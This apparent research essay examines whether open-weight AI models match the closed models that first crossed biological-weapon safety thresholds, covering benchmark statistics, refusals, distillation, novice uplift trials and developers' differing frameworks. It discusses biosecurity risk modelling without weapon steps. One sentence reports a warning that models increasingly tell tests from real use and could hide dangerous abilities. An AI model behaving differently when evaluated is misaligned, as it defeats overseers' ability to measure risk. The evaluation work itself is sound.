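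DeepSeek's own report had made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Much of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro did well on the ones DeepSeek selected, and worse on CAISI's cyber challenges and two non-public task sets. CAISI had committed to its list before seeing the results, which rules out the most obvious kind of cherry-picking. A model that matched Opus 4.6 would score about 200 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, a gap seven times the stated margin. But that margin covers only chance variation within CAISI's benchmarks, not the larger uncertainty about which benchmarks to use.

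CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) said the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI tested it in cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics. Overall, it was similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. On a separate scale for cyber alone, it was similar to Opus 4.6, then four months old.

CAISI uses the simplest version of item response theory, which treats ability as a single number and assumes that every task is equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. Two models that take the same test and get the same weighted total therefore receive the same ability, even if one succeeded only in biology and the other only in software. CAISI defends the choice by citing its simplicity and how well it predicts results, and gave each of V4 Pro's five domains equal weight. This is reasonable for a general index,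 but it lets strength in mathematics make up for weakness in the life sciences, which is a serious limitation here because mathematics is little help to someone trying to make a weapon.

A statistical method designed for exams may also not suit AI data. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks involve far fewer test-takers and far more questions than human exams, and that the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. CAISI's overall scale for GLM-5.2 rests on 35 models. CAISI also used the same statistical model to fill in V4 Pro's score on one cyber benchmark from a subset of the tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), however, argue that explicit statistical models make benchmarking more reliable, partly because they quantify uncertainty better and estimate how difficult each item is. An average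 with unstated assumptions would not improve on CAISI's scale. The better remedy is to publish the domain scores next to the total, as CAISI does.

### How far behind, and behind what

Epoch found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. On Epoch's index, the average gap was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the average lag since 2023 at three months.

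The four-month lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and recomputed the index each time. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, meaning the closed model was not significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. Epoch says even this may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

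The lag also varies by domain. In October 2026, Barry applied a cyber version of Epoch's index to GLM-5.3, the successor of GLM-5.2, and found a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but like the older Opus 4.5 on long exercises in simulated networks, so the lag ranged from four to seven months even within cyber.

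Two models with similar scores on short tasks can differ widely on long ones. Suppose an exercise has 32 steps, each depending on the last. A model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time finishes about 52% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time finishes about 19%. On a quiz that tests single steps, their scores would be three points apart. Making a biological weapon is also a long process, so similar scores on short biology questions could hide a difference of this kind.

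The gap between open and closed models can widen without any open model getting worse. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a September 2026 report by Mozilla, which advocates open models, that put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on another general index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By late November, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, by 18 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and American companies had released stronger models.

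For a danger threshold, though, the relevant comparison is with the closed models that first received stricter safeguards in 2025, not the newest ones. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has 151.6 points on Epoch's index, 8 more than Opus 4, and CAISI puts V4 Pro level with GPT-5, whose Thinking version OpenAI treated as High. Whether the current lag is four months or nine, the best open models of 2026 have therefore caught up with those 2025 models in general capability, though not necessarily in the abilities that the thresholds describe.

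### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Suppose one model answers 52 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 48 of a different 100. The difference is 4 points, and its standard error is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.071,

or about 7 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly −10 to +18 points. Zero lies inside it, and an evaluator would report no significant difference. But a lead of 15 points lies inside it as well. The test was too small to tell, and a smaller one would have made "no significant difference" even easier to obtain.

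To show that two models are equally capable, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, say 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference between their scores fits inside it. If both models score around 50% and each gets its own random sample of questions, the interval shrinks to 5 points either way at about 770 questions per model. With that many questions, it fits inside the margin only if the two scores are identical. For an 80% chance of success when the models really are equal, the evaluator needs about 2,100 questions per model.

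Giving both models the same questions greatly reduces the uncertainty, because variation in question difficulty largely cancels. Only the questions on which the models disagree then contribute to the uncertainty. In the example above, suppose both models had answered the same 100 questions, with only the first model right on 12 and only the second right on 8. The interval would narrow to about −5 to +13. With disagreement on 20% of questions, about 310 shared questions would give the same precision as the 770.

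It also helps to read the individual questions on which the models differ. If two models have the same total score but differ on a third of the questions, their knowledge differs, and the few questions most relevant to the danger may all be ones that only one model gets right.

Tests of dangerous knowledge are often much too small to show that two models are equal within a small margin. Opus 4 got 17 of Anthropic's 33 questions about biological weapons right. If an open model also got 17 right on a separate set of 33, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −24 to +24 percentage points. The same problem arises on a larger CAISI test of 285 security challenges. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of them, and Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in CAISI's earlier evaluation. If the samples are treated as independent, the interval for Opus 4.6's lead runs from −1 to +15 points. CAISI also drew on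 other benchmarks when it judged the two models similar in cyber, but its verdict doesn't show that they are equal within a small margin.

No general rule sets the right margin for treating two models as equally capable. On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.28 higher than Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4. A margin of 0.30 on that task would count the two models as equal, so it would be useless for deciding which safeguards each one needs.

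### GLM-5.2 and the private benchmark

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it wrote that on standard coding benchmarks the model sat roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at similar token consumption, meaning that the models read and wrote similar amounts of text. CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. The scores from CAISI's two 2026 evaluations, in per cent, show where the disagreement lies:

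| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7 | 44 | 41 | 60 | 60.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 | 74 | 73 | 79 | 87.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (public, science) | 91.4 | 90 | 87 | 91 | 90.9 |

GLM-5.2 scores about 4 points below Opus 4.6 on the public software benchmark and about 18 points below it on PortBench. An obvious explanation is contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test questions or something very close to them. A contaminated model can recall an answer it could not have worked out, and keeping the questions private removes that advantage.

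However, the table alone doesn't prove contamination. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, has almost the same pair of software scores as GLM-5.2. PortBench may spread models out more, or require a kind of sustained work that smaller models do poorly. Narrow optimisation, in which a developer tunes a model for the style of task in popular benchmarks without training on the questions themselves, would also produce the pattern. Epoch considers it plausible that open-model developers do this more aggressively than closed-model developers.

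Z.ai's claim has independent support on its own ground. Mozilla charted results from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of work on a computer's command line, for which the testing company vals.ai ran every model in the same scaffold. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.7 there and about four points behind Opus 4.8. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched it with GPT-5.4. So the closed counterpart of this one open model depends on who measured it and how:

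| Measure | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Opus 4.7 | Tom's Hardware |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Cyber scale | Opus 4.6 | CAISI |
| Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | UK AISI |
| Long cyber exercises | Opus 4.5 | UK AISI |
| Overall scale | GPT-5.2 | CAISI |
| PortBench | GPT-5.4 mini | CAISI |

Z.ai's statement therefore looks fair for the standard benchmarks it names, but too generous for software ability in general. A test the developer could not have prepared for deserves more weight in judging danger, since a person attempting something harmful would also bring problems that no benchmark contains. But PortBench is a single benchmark of one kind of task, and outsiders can't inspect it for mistakes, so it would be a poor basis for concluding that GLM-5.2 also trails in biology.

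Open models don't always do worse on fresh tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a trial from November 2026 in which A Security, an Israeli company, built new web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86% per run. Both matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. However, each application contained only 14 flaws, so the difference between 86% and 93% is one flaw. A Security also ran the models inside its own product and included none from Anthropic.

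### Imitation, and what hides parity

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This can pass on real skill, in which case the new model's benchmark scores may be accurate. But the new model copies the stronger one best on the kinds of questions the developer asked, so its scores may overstate how well it handles everything else. Thezvi thinks this happened to some extent with Kimi K3, which he expects to do better on benchmarks than in practice. But Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some experts doubt the White House's claim that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

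If distillation did play a large part, it would particularly weaken the inference that the two models are equally capable in biology. When a closed model refuses hazardous questions, a model distilled from it has mostly refusals to learn from in that area. The distilled model could then approach the original in coding and mathematics while knowing much less about the hazardous biology that the threshold covers, unless it learned this from its other training data.

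Evaluations can underestimate an open model in other ways. People who run the weights themselves can introduce errors, or compress the model to save memory and lose some of its ability. CAISI guarded against this with GLM-5.2 by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results before relying on its own set-up. An adversary can also train an open model further on the relevant skill, and a comparison of the released versions doesn't measure this. An open model can therefore catch up with a closed reference model some time after release, through work that neither developer did.

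### Refusals and false parity

Refusals can make a closed model look no better than a weaker open one. Suppose a closed model could answer 80% of a set of biology questions correctly but refuses a quarter of them, regardless of difficulty, so it scores 60%. An open model that refuses nothing and gets 60% right looks equal, although it is about 170 points weaker on CAISI's scale. Refusals caused a similar gap between the scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, which have identical weights.

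Some products distort the comparison further by changing models mid-conversation. Semafor reports that Fable makes users switch to a less powerful model when they ask even simple questions about biology. An outsider who tested the public version would partly be measuring that weaker model.

CAISI partly addresses this problem by running its capability tests on closed models with their system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers that block answers, switched off. The clearest example of how much this can matter is in cyber, where the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a benchmark of exploit development, while the leading American models scored 76.2% with the American models' safeguards disabled. K3's own safeguards did not block the work. If the institutes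 had used the public versions of the American models, refusals would probably have hidden much of the gap.

But CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers train into the models themselves. This could bias a comparison in biology, since GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did. Comparing helpful-only versions of both models would solve this. Anyone with the skill can make one from open weights, but outsiders depend on the developer to provide one for a closed model.

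Without one, an evaluator can still bound the closed model's score by counting all its refusals first as wrong and then as right. For the model in the example, which scores 60% and refuses 25%, the bounds are 60% and 85%. If an open model that refuses nothing scores 90% on the same questions, it has at least matched the closed model on that test, apart from sampling error. If it scores 70%, nobody can tell from the test which model is more capable.

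## Whether biology test scores measure help to a novice

Suppose an open model answers every biology test as well as Claude Opus 4, with refusals accounted for. The third premise is the further claim that these answers track the danger the thresholds describe, which is serious help to a person with little training.

### What the tests ask

Most of these tests are written exams. The Virology Capabilities Test asks practical laboratory questions but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that the experts who averaged about 22% on it were answering questions in their own specialties.

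This scoring rule makes gaps in knowledge look larger than they are. Suppose a question has five statements about virology and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time gets 0.85⁵, or about 44%. The model's score is twice the expert's, although its accuracy on each statement is only 11 percentage points higher.

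Developers also use several other tests for this threshold. Anterola and colleagues judged which of them are saturated:

| Test | What it asks | Human baseline | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all correct statements about practical virology | About 22% (expert average) | No, leading models score about 52% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Explain what went wrong in a laboratory protocol | 42% (median expert) | Nearly |
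| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in procedures that scientists wrote up from their own work | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | No |
| Long-form threat questions | Write detailed answers about the process of creating a biological threat | – | Yes |

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not available online, so a model can't have memorised them. The long-form questions are now the least useful of the four tests. OpenAI acknowledges that its models have saturated them, and Anterola and colleagues don't use them as a main indicator for that reason.

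Anterola and colleagues use the virology test as their primary indicator of practical knowledge, although Anthropic regards it as saturated. They disagree mostly about what "saturated" means. Models can still score higher, so the test can still rank them, but beating the experts no longer sets a model apart.

Some open models now score higher than experts on two biology tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve other open models. On the 107 text-only questions of a revised virology test, GLM-5.2 had the highest score at 56.4%, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52%, and experts scored 21.1%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern, all thirteen models scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with an expert reference of 31%.

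Free-form answers avoid the oddities of multiple choice but need a grader. For World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions about research scenarios, Reflection AI used a jury of three language models. All three were also being tested, which is a reason to trust the scores less.

Some newer tests are meant to measure laboratory judgement. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a larger set of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. A novice following a published procedure needs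 less of this judgement than a drug researcher, but will need some as soon as an experiment fails.

### Success as a chain of stages

Anterola and colleagues explain why even a large gain in knowledge may add little danger. They divide the making and use of a biological weapon into stages, some of which mainly require information and others equipment, materials or hands-on skill. An attacker has to complete every stage, so the probability of success is a product:

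P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ.

Each *p* is the probability of completing a stage given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a model doubles the attacker's chance of completing the informational stage. The last column shows a hypothetical future in which three of the other barriers have also fallen.

| Stage | Main barrier | Without the model | With the model | If other barriers also fall |
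|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Materials | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Hands-on skill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Hands-on skill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Physical and operational | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All five | | 0.00008 | 0.00016 | 0.02 |

The model doubles the overall chance of success from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 6,250, which is still tiny. Doubling the chance of passing a hard stage would have had the same effect, but the hard stages have more room to improve. The informational stage, now at 0.8, can improve by at most another quarter, whereas each stage at 0.1 could still improve tenfold. If three of those stages also rose to 0.5, success would be 250 times as likely as without the model.

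Even a tiny probability of success can carry a large risk. Anterola and colleagues define risk as the number of attempts per year, times the probability of success, times the harm per success. They assign no values to attempts or harm in biology, but if there were ten serious attempts a year and a success killed a million people, the model in the example would raise the expected deaths from 800 to 1,600 a year. It might also raise the number of attempts, by persuading people who would otherwise have given up early that they could succeed. So the chain model shows that we can't judge how likely the whole attempt is to succeed from a test of information alone, but it doesn't show that help with information is harmless.

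The paper adds several qualifications, and they mostly make its picture less reassuring. Some stages offer more than one route, and an attacker needs only one of them to work. The probability for such a stage is

1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ),

where each *r* is the chance that one route works. Three routes with a 10% chance each give about 27%, so treating the stage as a single route would understate the total by a factor of 2.7. This assumes that the attacker can try all three and that failures are independent. A novice who fails at one for lack of skill will probably fail at the others for the same reason, so the true figure for novices should be lower.

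The physical barriers are also weakening. Anterola and colleagues cite laboratory automation, software that plans experiments for non-experts, and systems that guide a person's work through smart glasses. They also cite a 2025 paper by Brent and McKelvey arguing that current models can talk a user through a demanding virological procedure. None of this work demonstrates a complete path to a weapon, but Anterola and colleagues say it makes the protection from physical barriers "a monitored, time-limited assumption".

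The stage probabilities have to come from expert judgement, because there have been essentially no sophisticated modern attacks to check them against. Anterola and colleagues found no biological evaluation that is unsaturated, accepted across the field and broad enough to cover the whole chain. Their preferred threshold therefore requires evidence that a model helps at the stages that now hold attackers back. It treats an expert-level virology score as a precondition that models have already met.

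### What happens when novices use the models

An uplift trial tests the missing link directly, but the answer depends heavily on who takes part and what they have to do.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that, on biology tasks done on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study covered eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. However, the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. A benchmark measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, and some of that performance is lost when a novice has to write the questions.

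*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a very different result from the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five harmless tasks that together model a demanding virology workflow. They had a fully equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions, but no instructor or written protocol.

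Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have made success anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely.

The models in the trial included Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 added near the end, and all ran without safety classifiers. These are largely the models whose virology scores alarmed people in 2025. Some participants were therefore using a reference model itself, but the trial found no significant gain in completed work.

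The trial did find signs of a smaller benefit. People with language models did better at four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. They also got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

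The same analysis estimated the effect on the whole core sequence directly, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Using the chain model to multiply 1.42 across three stages would give a factor of about 2.9. The data don't support that larger figure, though they are too limited to rule out every value near it.

The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.

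### How to read the laboratory result

Someone could conclude from this trial that virology scores are irrelevant to novices, because what novices lack is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from doing the work. Some evidence supports this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a similar pattern among professional scientists, who use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

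In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge that explanation. They reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including about which materials and method to use. Some of that advice would have caused even a novice with perfect lab technique to fail. They also report that newer models give more accurate advice on the same problems. If bad advice was a large part of the barrier, the 2025 result is already weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

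Hong and colleagues found that people with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. They suggest that novices may be unable to recognise a wrong answer or think of the next question, whereas the benchmarks use questions that experts wrote in technical language. Rodriguez and colleagues' finding doesn't validate the benchmarks either. If a model outscores experts on virology questions but still leads a novice to the wrong materials, its score is a poor measure of help. Better advice also doesn't show that novices can complete the laboratory work, which only another trial could measure.

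No one has published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Reflection AI is in the early stages of running some, but has so far published only a planning exercise with 20 people. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory project involving a known pandemic virus. A specialist graded the plans on 14 weighted points. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

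Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without a model, so it didn't measure uplift. Its participants also had no scientific or technical education, while the thresholds concern people with a basic technical background. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial also doesn't show whether the single high score was a fluke or a sign that perhaps one user in ten can get a lot out of the model, which would matter more for a danger threshold than the average score.

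Forecasters seem to have taken both the trial and the chain model into account. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That increase is much smaller than the laboratory uplift, but doubling that risk would still be alarming.

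### Whether general ability predicts hazardous knowledge

Most open models have far more published results in mathematics and coding than in biology, so people often infer their biology ability from their mathematics and coding results. This works fairly well when the differences in ability are large. Anterola and colleagues list approximate scores on the virology test that rise with each generation. OpenAI's models went from 30% for GPT-4o to 41% for GPT-5 and 52% for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's went from 35% for Opus 4 to 38% for Opus 4.5 and 42% for Opus 4.6. Models that are trained on more of the scientific literature and reason better about it should also be better at virology, unless someone intervenes to prevent it.

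Among models of similar strength, general ability is a much poorer guide to hazardous knowledge. Reflection AI found that Kimi K3 scored 50.5% on the revised virology test, the same as its weaker predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Beam ranked eighth of thirteen on general molecular biology but first on human pathogens, and it scored 62.4% on a test of chemical-weapons knowledge, far below GLM-5.3's 78.2%. Some of this is noise. With about 100 questions per test, the margin of error for a single score is roughly 10 points, and Beam led the next four models on pathogens by one point or less. But noise that large is also a reason not to infer a model's hazardous knowledge from that of models with similar general rankings.

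A developer can also deliberately separate hazardous knowledge from general ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous subjects, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, far more than safeguards added after training had withstood.

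This is direct evidence against inferring danger from parity in general capability. OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss. But the experiment has limits that matter for current open models. Its models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a much larger one might use related science to reconstruct some of what the filter removed. Filtered models could also still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so a determined user may be able to restore some of the missing knowledge.

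So the correlation can serve as a default only when nothing is known about the training data. The type of filtering also matters. For Beam, Reflection AI says it removed personal data and sexual content, and it leaves filtering for specific harms to future models. That gives no reason to expect a gap in Beam's biology knowledge, and its pathogen score doesn't show one. If a developer can document a filter aimed at hazardous biology, there is much less reason to presume that its model matches the reference model in that area, though the developer should still test whether the filter worked.

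### What a score can support

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), James Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Anthropic's approach sounds like the reverse, since most of its tests can only rule danger out.

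The two views concern different steps in the inference from a test score to danger. Krueger's remark fits the first step, from the score to the ability. A high score establishes that the model has the tested ability, while a low score may only mean that the evaluator failed to elicit it. The asymmetry reverses in the second step, from the ability to the danger. The ability may be necessary for serious help without being sufficient, so its absence could rule out the danger more firmly than its presence could establish it.

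A low score can therefore support a rule-out, provided that the tested ability is necessary and the evaluator made a real attempt to get the model's best performance. A single test rarely guarantees the first condition. A model that is weak at virology might still help at a different stage of the chain, or with a chemical weapon, which a virology test doesn't cover. On the second condition, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

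A high score is much weaker evidence that a model could seriously help a novice than people tend to think. Suppose that 95% of the models that could do so beat the experts on a virology test, and that 80% of the models that couldn't also beat them. Beating the experts then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises a 20% probability to about 23%. Failing to beat them multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25, which lowers the same 20% to about 6%. These percentages are invented, but thirteen out of thirteen open models clear the expert mark on human pathogens. Unless nearly all of them are dangerous, the true pass rate among models that couldn't seriously help a novice can hardly be low.

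If an open model matches Opus 4 on these tests, evaluators therefore can't use them to show that it is below the threshold. Ruling out the threshold with a low score is also harder for an open model than for a closed one, because the score has to stay low whatever users do with the weights. An evaluator would have to test the model without its refusals, with a search tool, and after further training on the missing subject.

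## Why one developer's threshold fits another developer's model poorly

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a lower threshold for help with biological weapons, worded so similarly that people often treat the three as the same threshold. The fourth premise relies on that similarity. A Moonshot model can be given an Anthropic model's classification only if Anthropic's threshold has a definite meaning when applied to the Moonshot model.

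### Three similar wordings

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework as Anterola and colleagues quote it.

| | Anthropic (CB-1) | OpenAI (High) | Google DeepMind (CBRN uplift level 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
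| With what | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Reference scenarios" |
| Compared with what | No baseline in the wording; the 2025 tests used the tools of 2023 | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No baseline in the wording |
| Scale of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
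| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Google, in its own assessment |

Anterola and colleagues conclude that the three thresholds all broadly mean serious help to people of modest ability who want a known kind of weapon. But Google describes these people by their resources, while Anthropic and OpenAI describe them by their training. A virologist with a doctorate but no money therefore fits only Google's description, while a rich group whose only scientist has a bachelor's degree fits only the other two.

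The choice of baseline can also change how much a model appears to help. Suppose novices complete a task 10% of the time with 2021 tools, 15% with 2023 tools and 30% with a new model. The model triples their success rate against OpenAI's 2021 baseline but only doubles it against Anthropic's 2023 baseline.

Definitions of the scale of harm are just as loose. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause about 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would pass that mark but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold, which is in the thousands. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats as an example.

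Google's wording differs in kind because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people attempt an attack, and testing the model cannot reveal that number. Suppose a model raises each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. Each attempt then adds one expected death, so the same model adds five expected deaths a year if there are five attempts and 5,000 if there are 5,000.

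### Tests that outsiders cannot run

Much of the evidence behind the 2025 decisions came from tests that other developers cannot use. OpenAI built its test of obscure laboratory knowledge with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published it. SecureBio's tests on human pathogens and molecular biology are also private. Anterola and colleagues note that only Anthropic runs its kind of trial with experts, and that nobody else can replicate it. Anthropic also withheld the details of the attacks it was most worried about, to avoid encouraging anyone. The policies don't fill these gaps, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's policy contains no details of its capability tests.

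Developers have good reason to keep the details of these tests secret, since published questions end up in training data and a detailed account of a feared attack could help an attacker. But the secrecy means Moonshot cannot find out how Kimi K2 would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, so it can neither confirm nor contest a classification based on that trial.

The obstacle is smaller for Anthropic, which could download Kimi K2 and run the trial itself. An outside body such as SecureBio or a government institute could also give the same private test to open and closed models. The results would be comparable, but someone would still have to decide which ones put a model over the threshold.

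### Judgement instead of a pass mark

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it doesn't have High capability. If a model exceeds the thresholds, the group can recommend safeguards or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or sessions with experts. OpenAI describes the final determination as a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

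An outsider can't infer a hidden pass mark from the published scores, because GPT-5 Thinking and o3 got nearly equal scores but different labels.

Anthropic has trouble applying its own thresholds. According to Anterola and colleagues, it wrote in its April 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model crosses the CB-1 threshold. In February, Anthropic had said of a different threshold, for automated AI research, that showing a model had not crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a developer with full access to its own model cannot confidently apply a threshold it wrote, an outsider who applies that threshold to a Chinese model using benchmark scores is unlikely to do better.

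A judgement based on many results may well be more accurate than a rule based on one score. But it is hard to apply to another developer's model, because that developer may not have the same kinds of evidence.

### A model or a product

In July 2025, OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, a product with tools such as a browser, as High when it launched. SecureBio had found the agent better than o3 mainly on tasks where searching helped. The following month, OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) still placed o3 itself below High.

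During SecureBio's testing, ChatGPT agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then did worse than o3 on the pathogen and molecular biology questions. OpenAI attributes the drop to an apparent change in how the product worked. A score for ChatGPT agent therefore applies to one configuration at one time.

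Anyone who claims that an open model matches GPT-5 also has to say which part of GPT-5 it matches. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a system made of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, with smaller versions taking over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI announced the High designation for the reasoning model.

With open weights, the user chooses the tools. An open model that matches o3 without tools matches a model below the High threshold, but someone could add a browser and search software to bring it closer to ChatGPT agent. It is uncertain how close it would get, because OpenAI describes the agent as a new model in o3's family, not as o3 with a browser. A fair comparison would test the closed product against the best system a capable user could build around the open weights, which is harder than testing either model alone.

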